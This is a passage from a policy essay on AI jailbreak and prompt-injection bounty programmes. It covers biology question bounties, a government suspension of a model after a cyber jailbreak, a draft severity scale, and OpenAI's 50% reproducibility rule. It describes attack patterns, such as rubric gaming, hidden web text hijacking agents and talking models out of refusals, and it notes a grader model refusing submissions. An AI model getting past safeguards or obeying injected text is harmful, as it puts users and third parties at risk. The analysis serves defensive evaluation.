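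| Version of the safeguards | Attempts | Attacks that answered more than five questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four complete successes against the original design took an average of 27 hours each, by the participants' own estimates. The one success against its replacement took 100 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last version in an estimated 1,736 hours. That version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so Anthropic could have strong protection without annoying nearly half its users. However, the rate in the last row is based on a single serious attack, and one more would have doubled it.

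A system may also have a universal jailbreak even if nobody wins the bounty. Participants found none for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A well-funded attacker would be more like those experts than like a typical participant.

AISI's staff are experts of this kind, and according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. But finding them is getting harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to get biological misuse answers from one leading system and over seven hours to get them from another released six months later. The attack that worked on the earlier system was already public, so Anthropic's interest in jailbreaks circulating on forums looks sensible.

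The improvement is mostly confined to biology. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at AISI, said his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, and a few timings from one skilled team are weak evidence of how long anyone else would need. He attributes the progress to targeted investment by the companies, because greater capability alone has not made models much harder to jailbreak. If he is right, safeguards will be weakest on the subjects that the companies have not targeted.

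Both companies already work with AISI, but there are two reasons to pay strangers as well. First, AISI tests particular versions of a system, while a standing bounty stays open as the company changes its classifiers. Second, a bounty adds variety to the testing. HackerOne, which makes its money from such programmes, credits the February winners with finding edge cases that Anthropic needed to look at again. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol and credited internal and external testing, but this is the company's own assessment and doesn't separate the bounty's contribution from that of hired testers.

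### How the companies grade an answer

Anthropic graded its first test by comparing each answer with what its model would have said without safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues first put the ten questions to a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. An AI system used its answers to write a rubric for each question, listing the information a full answer would contain. When a participant submitted an answer, a grading model counted how many of these items the answer included. The answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average.

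The method is quick and consistent, but participants learned to exploit it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful ones had mainly beaten the rubric rather than the classifiers. Some generated very long answers that earned points through their length. Others asked a milder question than the one on the list and still got credit. The researchers thought many of the high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than the scores suggested.

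Anthropic used Claude to grade submissions in the February challenge, but Claude refused to grade about 1% of them overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most of the affected participants ran the grader again. Anthropic later worked out that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. It regraded, by hand or machine, the work of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

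The choice of questions also strongly affects the result. In the first test, participants answered the easiest question in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four. A company that filled its list with questions like the hardest one could truthfully announce that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, without having strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has gone from ten questions to five, so each choice matters more.

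A deeper problem is that the rubric comes from the model's own answers. If the unguarded model is wrong about a step, an answer that repeats the mistake will score well. A jailbreak can also introduce errors, because the techniques that get a request past the safeguards make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. A grader that rewards detail could therefore pass an answer that would ruin the attacker's experiment.

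Anthropic's March 2026 rules base the reward on an answer's accuracy as well as its detail, which should catch some of these cases. But even a correct answer may not give uplift, because another company's chatbot may supply the same information for free. Willison pasted the first question of the February challenge into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it answered confidently. The reader must also be able to carry out what the answer describes.

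### What novices did with AI in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that last point directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of what a novice could have gained from those models after a successful jailbreak.

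Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a biologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial carried a gene for a fluorescent protein and was not a weapon. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it.

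The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More people in the AI group than in the internet group reached each of the intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

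Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely, but it can't show that there was none.

For written work, by contrast, AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used AI instead of the internet alone. A bounty grader marks the written plan, but the trial suggests that much of the difficulty comes afterwards, in the lab.

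The trial is not a safe guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed the models a photograph of their work. Someone with a biology degree might get much more from the same answers. Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. AISI reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link between use and success in cell growing and did not find it.

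A company doesn't need to settle this question each time a bounty report comes in. Uplift depends mainly on what the model can do without its safeguards, so the company can study it separately for each new model, with laboratory trials if necessary. The bounty reviewer then only has to decide whether the researcher removed the safeguards, and a rubric based on the unguarded model's answers suits that task reasonably well. The company or the researcher would be wrong, though, to present a $50,000 award as proof that somebody could have built a weapon.

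### Dangers of running the bounty

If AI might make a deadly epidemic even slightly more likely, a $50,000 bounty is a small price for finding a hole in the safeguards before an attacker does. The bounty also compensates the researcher, who may spend a hundred hours looking for the hole and has to give up the credit of publishing it.

A successful participant ends up with the model's answers. Sharma and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves. They also recommended that testers use questions close to what a real attacker would need to know. These aims conflict, since the more realistic a question is, the more harm its answer could do. Anthropic's current rules describe the list only as harmful biological questions. A non-disclosure agreement forbids participants to share the answers, but someone could still steal a laptop containing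 them.

Participants in a bounty also get practice in extracting weapons information, and they learn when they have succeeded. The companies try to limit this risk by vetting applicants. OpenAI asked applicants to its GPT-5 bounty for their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. By July 2026 it was asking only for name, affiliation and experience. Those details would probably keep out applicants with no relevant background, but the company can learn little from them about an applicant's intentions. However, an attacker could already practise on the public models without applying, and joining the bounty would give the company his name and a record of his methods. Anthropic says it also uses its programme to test whether its monitoring can detect attacks.

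These dangers seem manageable with private access and carefully chosen questions. An open contest on biology would be harder to defend. Anthropic's only public challenge was about chemical weapons, and Willison posted its first question on his blog the day it opened.

Researchers have more reason to complain about the power the companies keep. Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI awards money for partial success as it sees fit. Each company writes the questions, marks the answers and pays for failures in its own product, and it can use an unclaimed prize for publicity. A researcher who gets four answers out of five can't know in advance whether they will receive $20,000 or nothing. Discretion can also benefit researchers, as when Anthropic paid two February entrants who hadn't qualified for a prize.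 A published scale for partial results would still be fairer, and it needn't reveal the questions.

Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. GitLab publishes its flaws after patching them, but AI companies have more reason for secrecy. A company's fix protects only its own model, and the same technique may work on a competitor's model or on a downloadable one that nobody can patch.

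That excuse covers the technique itself, but not how many universal jailbreaks researchers have reported, how long each took to fix or how many claims the company rejected. Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues published many figures of this kind for Anthropic's earlier rounds, so the company can evidently release them. But Anthropic chose when to publish and what to include, and a participant who thought the numbers were misleading would need permission to say why.

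The secrecy can also reduce safety. Suppose a researcher jailbreaks Claude and suspects that the same technique would work on GPT-5.6. Under Anthropic's terms, she needs the company's express consent before telling OpenAI. Anthropic could consent in advance to confidential reports to other AI developers, which would still keep the method from the public.

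## Cyberattacks: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* records that Anthropic's 2024 jailbreak bounty covered cyberattacks as well as weapons. The standing programme that followed pays only for answers to biological questions. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models over a cyber jailbreak that the company considered minor. Anthropic withdrew both, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. A bounty programme could use such a scale to set payments, although Anthropic designed it for deciding how urgently to respond.

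### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that this model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled people. The company therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its scheme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anyone could use Fable 5, but according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

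Before the release, Anthropic ran a bounty on Fable 5's classifiers. Participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, the company said in a statement that ITPro quotes, and outside red-teaming organisations then found none either. The test was fairly short compared with Anthropic's first trial of its classifiers, on CBRN questions, in which participants spent over 3,000 hours. Searching for universal jailbreaks also reveals little about narrow ones, which unlock a single kind of behaviour.

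Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way past the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning.

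The administration and Anthropic describe that Friday differently. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter imposing export controls, which required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

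In a statement that evening, Anthropic objected to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users over a "narrow potential jailbreak", and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. Sources disagree about whether Anthropic had taken Amazon's report seriously. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first refused to do anything about the finding, which a source close to Anthropic denied. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecoms company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The jailbreak may therefore explain only part of the government's reaction.

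The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was back online the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

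A bounty probably would not have prevented any of this. Anthropic had Amazon's report before the White House heard of it, so the company did not need a bounty to learn about the flaw. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and they had no agreed way to settle the question.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

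Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it asked to reproduce the exploit demonstration succeeded, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to a Mythos-class model.

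Anthropic ran this test itself while it was trying to get its product back on sale. It named the models but did not publish the prompts or the code, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

The best independent account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request about this code and accepted another. Moussouris considers the second the kind of request that defenders make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

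Moussouris therefore denies that the researchers bypassed a guardrail. Fortune (2026) reported her view that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk of attackers using the technique. She and a group of colleagues signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, though she says the others had not read the report.

After Fable 5's return, she also wrote that other leading models would find the same bugs, but she doesn't describe running those models. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but that finding doesn't cover what weaker models can do. Administration officials heard Anthropic's argument about other models on 12 June and still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's comparison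 therefore has some expert support but apparently no published replication. The design of Amazon's experiment still makes the comparison plausible, because spotting a flaw that is already in public databases doesn't show that a model can find one that nobody else can.

### The separate claim by Pliny the Liberator

Amazon's report is easy to confuse with a claim that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaks, made on X shortly after the launch. Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny also posted what was supposedly the model's hidden setup text. (Anthropic does not count that as a security risk, and publishes such texts itself.)

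Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had talked the model out of its own refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information already in public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous material.

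The company accepts that Amazon's researchers got something its classifiers should have blocked, but says the result was harmless. By contrast, it denies that Pliny got past the classifiers. Others were less careful to distinguish a model's refusals from its classifiers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), for example, simply said that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

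Fable 5 routes risky questions to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a researcher may think he has jailbroken Fable 5 when he is reading an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say that this had happened to Pliny, but anyone triaging a report should first check the logs to see which model answered.

### Attackers and defenders ask for the same help

Programmers routinely ask about flaws in code, whereas hardly anyone has an everyday reason to ask how to make a pathogen. A company has to find the flaws in its software to repair them, and a criminal has to find them to break in. An engineer who has repaired a flaw may run the attack on her own program to see whether it still works. Somebody else could use the same script as an exploit against a server whose owner hasn't installed the repair.

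(All this concerns people who ask a model for help. The incidents in which AI companies' own agents carried out attacks that nobody had asked for raise different questions.)

Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
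| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; repairing simple or known flaws; analysing malware | Allow it |

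The list of high-risk dual uses includes "bug bounties", along with hacking and penetration testing. So Anthropic intends Fable 5 to refuse some of the work that researchers do for ordinary bounties, including Anthropic's own.

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the company sets it to block some that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users.

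Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only gets the model to answer requests inside the margin, or perhaps an ambiguous request just beyond it. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal ones are the most serious. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, as minor.

That classification is open to argument. Anthropic's own list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, and Amazon's researchers got code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic calls the work routine defence, which fits Moussouris's account of scripts that check repairs. The category depends partly on what the user intends to do with the code, so reading the code isn't enough to classify it.

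Anthropic repaired the flaw anyway by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that routine work sent to Fable 5 now goes to Opus 4.8, while attackers can use foreign or downloaded models. She compares this with the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and browsers shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could break.

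The comparison is imperfect, since encryption mainly protects people, whereas a tool that finds flaws also helps exploit them. But defenders lose a lot when a good model refuses to help them. Glasswing's partners verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the real figure is higher.

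A bounty could make this problem worse. If Anthropic paid for every minor jailbreak, researchers would report many ways to get harmless answers that fall inside the safety margin, and each fix would risk blocking more honest programmers. A sensible cyber bounty would therefore exclude jailbreaks that reach only the safety margin, or pay a token sum for them.

Anthropic also deals with dual use by checking the user instead of the request. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security professionals access to its models with fewer safeguards. The Defense tier covers work such as malware analysis. The Red Team tier adds authorised penetration testing and accepts only organisations. The Specialized tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic vets its members together with the US government. An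 answer that counts as a jailbreak for one customer may therefore be ordinary service for another, so a bounty for cyber jailbreaks has to specify which kind of account researchers should use.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic began drafting its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the points.

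The draft calls uplift "capability gain" and measures it by how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the output either matches an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker given a list of fifty flaws, only three of them real, still needs the expertise to pick out the three.

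Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

The other two measures concern how soon somebody might use the jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation measures how little skill and effort an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Skill here means skill with language models, so a jailbreak that only an expert prompter could make work would score low even if it were very useful to expert hackers.

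Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A technique gets full marks if it is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

If capability gain is zero, the reviewer rates the finding CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the total gives a provisional level, which Anthropic may raise but not lower. It might raise the level because one output is alarming in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or because the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others.

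Anthropic may also raise the severity level if it has no quick way to stop the jailbreak. Google, by contrast, gave the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks as a reason not to pay for them. The two positions are compatible, because a flaw that nobody can fix is more dangerous, but a company may still get less value from paying to hear about it.

Unlike CVSS, the CJS scale rates what a customer could do with the model's help. The score depends partly on what other companies' tools can do.

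### Log4Shell, and a baseline that keeps moving

Anthropic shows the effect of that dependence with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that a great many Java programs use to record events, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell vulnerability. In December 2021, assuming no other tool or model could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a new and serious capability. Today the model would do the same thing, but the jailbreak's capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The scoring would therefore stop, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

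This approach seems right in principle, because Anthropic protects nobody by blocking help that an attacker can get from a free scanner. But it depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and the draft does not say who should choose it.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct, Amazon's report shows little or no capability gain and might well be rated CJS-0, even though the government had suspected a national security threat. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could do the same, and the scale it published afterwards gives that comparison priority over every other rule. Amazon is helping to draft the scale, which gives some protection against bias, but the developer with the most to lose should not be the only one to run the comparison.

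The baseline also lets AI companies use each other's failures as an excuse. If two leading models will both help with the same attack, each company can rate its own jailbreak at zero because the other's model provides the same help. Neither has a reason to act first, since repairing one model alone would not stop an attacker. A government that could ask both companies to repair their models at once might reasonably give the flaw a higher rating.

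The baseline can move quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give software makers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws, starting with reports sent in January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the change because different models are increasingly finding the same flaws. If Anthropic expects other people's models to find a flaw within weeks, a high capability gain may not last much longer.

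One remedy would be a published list of reference tools and models, which an outside body such as CAISI could keep up to date. The reviewer would give each one the same code and see whether it found the same flaws. This check is far easier than its equivalent in biology because an engineer can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works. In biology, companies grade written answers to fixed questions because nobody can safely try out the instructions.

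### Whether two reviewers would agree

The reaction to Amazon's report isn't encouraging for the severity scale. Officials treated the report as a national security threat, Anthropic called it minor, and Moussouris, who had read it, as Anthropic had, considered it proper use of the model. They disagreed before anyone had tried to score the report, partly about whether it described a jailbreak at all.

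The scale should narrow some disagreements, because reviewers can count how many types of target a technique works on and how many attempts it takes. Capability gain, where small disagreements matter most, requires more judgment. Reviewers must decide what counts as expert-level work and what the consequences of misuse would be.

Two reviewers could give very different ratings to a jailbreak that is public, works on many kinds of target and takes no skill. If one thinks an expert would gain nothing from it, they score capability gain at 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. If the other thinks it would save an expert a little time, they score capability gain at 1. The high scores on the other three measures then count, and the jailbreak could be rated high on the scale. Anthropic could find out how often this happens by having several reviewers independently score the same old reports, but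 the draft mentions no such trial.

The floor would not help in this case, because it stops Anthropic from lowering a total it dislikes but not from scoring capability gain at zero from the start. The draft also does not state whether the discretion to raise a rating applies to a finding once scoring has stopped.

In late November 2026 Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft. It had invited criticism from companies, academics and governments, but no other developer appears to have announced that it rates jailbreaks this way.

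### The HackerOne programme, and the trouble with paying by score

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks, but it is unclear whether the programme pays researchers. Anthropic's announcements invite researchers to submit findings "for our review" and mention no reward. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")*, published on El lado del mal, the Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso calls it a bug bounty. However, he gives no amounts or terms, and people often call any HackerOne programme a bug bounty.

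Anthropic's ordinary security bounty pays for reports, but its May 2026 rules, which are older than the cyber programme, exclude jailbreaks and direct researchers to an email address. The biological bounty covers only its own list of questions. So a researcher with a serious cyber jailbreak knows where to send it, but has no published figure to help her judge whether a month's work is worthwhile.

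A cyber programme should also promise never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic makes this promise in its ordinary bounty but withholds that freedom in its biological one.

If Anthropic did pay, the CJS level would be an obvious way to set the amount, as GitLab uses CVSS for ordinary bugs. The draft does not propose this, so the following account of how it would work is hypothetical.

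Basing payments partly on discoverability would reward researchers for publicising jailbreaks. Suppose two researchers find equally powerful ones. The first tells only Anthropic and scores 0 for discoverability, while the second posts hers on a forum, reports it the next day and gets full marks. If the extra points lift her jailbreak to a higher severity level, she earns more for having put people at risk. The score is still a sensible guide to urgency, because Anthropic should deal with public techniques first.

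Counting discoverability towards the reward would also mean paying less for the hardest discoveries. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores 0 for discoverability even before secrecy is considered. Yet a company's own staff are least likely to find such a jailbreak, so outside researchers add most by finding it. Anthropic could avoid both problems by leaving discoverability out of the reward and making confidentiality a condition of payment.

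Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available when it assesses the jailbreak, not when the researcher reports it. If she submits a report on Monday and a competitor releases a better model on Thursday, her finding could fall to CJS-0 by the time a reviewer opens the file on Friday. Slow reviews would therefore save the company money. A fair programme would fix the baseline at the date of the report and record a later rating separately for deciding how fast to respond.

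A harder problem is that safe experiments are weak evidence of a large capability gain. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which put nobody's computers in danger, but Anthropic could reply that other models found the same flaws. To prove a large gain, a researcher would have to make the model find something that no other tool can, and the most convincing example is a new flaw in real software. She would then know about a flaw that criminals would pay for, and somebody would have to warn the software's maintainer, who has no part in the bounty programme.

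Anthropic could supply the targets by writing private test programs with hidden flaws and keeping only the flaws that Mythos 5 finds and the reference models miss. A researcher who got Fable 5 to find them would have shown real uplift without learning anything useful for attacking other people's systems. Anthropic would need to replace the programs as other models improved, and keep them off the internet so that no model could learn the answers in training. This would be a continuing expense, but reports would be simple to review because Anthropic would already know where every flaw was.

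## Prompt injection: OpenAI's rule that an attack must work half the time

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, a public programme for abuse and safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It pays for reports of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks another person's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI handles them through private campaigns such as its biological bounty.

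The programme covers three areas. The first is agents, including hijackings, leaks of the user's data and other harmful actions. This area also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting an agent to outside software such as an email account or a database. The second is OpenAI's own confidential information, including anything a model reveals about its hidden reasoning. The third is the integrity of accounts and the platform, such as ways to evade a ban or get past the controls against bots. OpenAI will also consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if its engineers can take a specific step to fix them.

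The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn it, a researcher has to report a severe flaw that reviewers can reproduce consistently, and recommend a way to fix or limit it. OpenAI keeps discretion over the amount. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* notes that a few days after the launch the programme had paid for two reports, at an average of $500. The average in OpenAI's older Security Bug Bounty was about $591 over the previous three months, so typical payments looked similar, although two reports are too few for a reliable comparison.

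The maximum rewards for security and safety reports are much further apart. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards to as much as $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product. The limit for an exceptional flaw stayed at $100,000, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a similar increase for safety reports, or any change to the 50% rule.

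The difference matters because OpenAI's safety and security teams sort reports together and may move them between their programmes. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an agent upload the user's files to a stranger's server. The model obeyed text it should have ignored, which sounds like a safety problem, but the software around it also failed to check where the files were going, which sounds like a security flaw. The researcher could earn several times as much if the security team takes the report. Google avoids this problem by having one panel pay the higher of two prices. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which price applies after a move.

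### Who the victim is

An indirect injection has an identifiable victim, the person whose agent the attacker hijacked. The agent's log records both what the victim asked for and what the agent did instead. As with the calendar attack on Gemini, a researcher can play both attacker and victim with two test accounts. OpenAI's security rules require researchers to use only their own accounts unless the company authorises otherwise, and SecurityWeek reports that the safety programme follows the same rules with some additions.

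A direct injection usually affects only the person who typed it, an objection Google also raised about jailbreaks. If a customer gets a shop's chatbot to write a rude poem, a reviewer can only read the poem and judge how embarrassing it is.

Some direct injections do have victims, because some agents have power over other people's property or data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an account of a public competition to attack AI agents, describes an agent that works as a medical clerk and has access to 100 patients' records. Its instructions forbid it to look up anyone except the current user, and the attacker has to talk it into revealing another patient's record. OpenAI had GPT-Red, an AI model that it trains to attack other models, attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*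 (2026), GPT-Red got the machine to sell an expensive item for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

A programme that excluded every direct injection would therefore turn away some serious reports. But the medical clerk also has an ordinary security flaw. The database should release only the logged-in patient's record, whatever query the model sends, and developers should not rely on the model's instructions to enforce that rule. OpenAI directs reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its security programme, which seems the right place for this case.

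### How many trials the 50% rule needs

OpenAI requires a hijack to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time", but its announcement doesn't give a number of trials, even though that number makes a large difference to whether an attack qualifies.

Suppose a reviewer runs each attack ten times and accepts it if it succeeds at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 30% should fail this test, but it has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. Five successes and five failures can occur in 252 orders, each with a probability of 0.3⁵ × 0.7⁵, so the chance of exactly five successes is about 10.3%. The chance of six or more successes adds about 4.7%.

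The same calculation gives the chance of passing for other success rates and longer tests:

| True success rate | At least 5 of 10 | At least 10 of 20 | At least 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |

With ten trials, a researcher whose attack really works 60% of the time still has about a one in six chance of being paid nothing. Twenty trials make both kinds of mistake less likely, and a hundred nearly eliminate them for these two attacks. If an attack works almost exactly half the time, no practical number of trials will show whether it meets the threshold, but a wrong decision then hardly matters.

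These figures assume that somebody chose the number of trials in advance and counted all of them. A researcher whose attack works 30% of the time could run ten batches of ten trials and would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least one batch succeed half the time or more. He could then submit a video of that batch without faking anything. A company should therefore run its own trials and ask researchers how many they ran in total, including the failures.

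OpenAI's rule is a practical problem because many real attacks are unreliable. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran attacks that had succeeded in a later competition on the models they had beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. That average doesn't show how many would pass OpenAI's rule, since the attacks could all work half the time, or they could be a mix of some that always work and others that succeeded once by luck.

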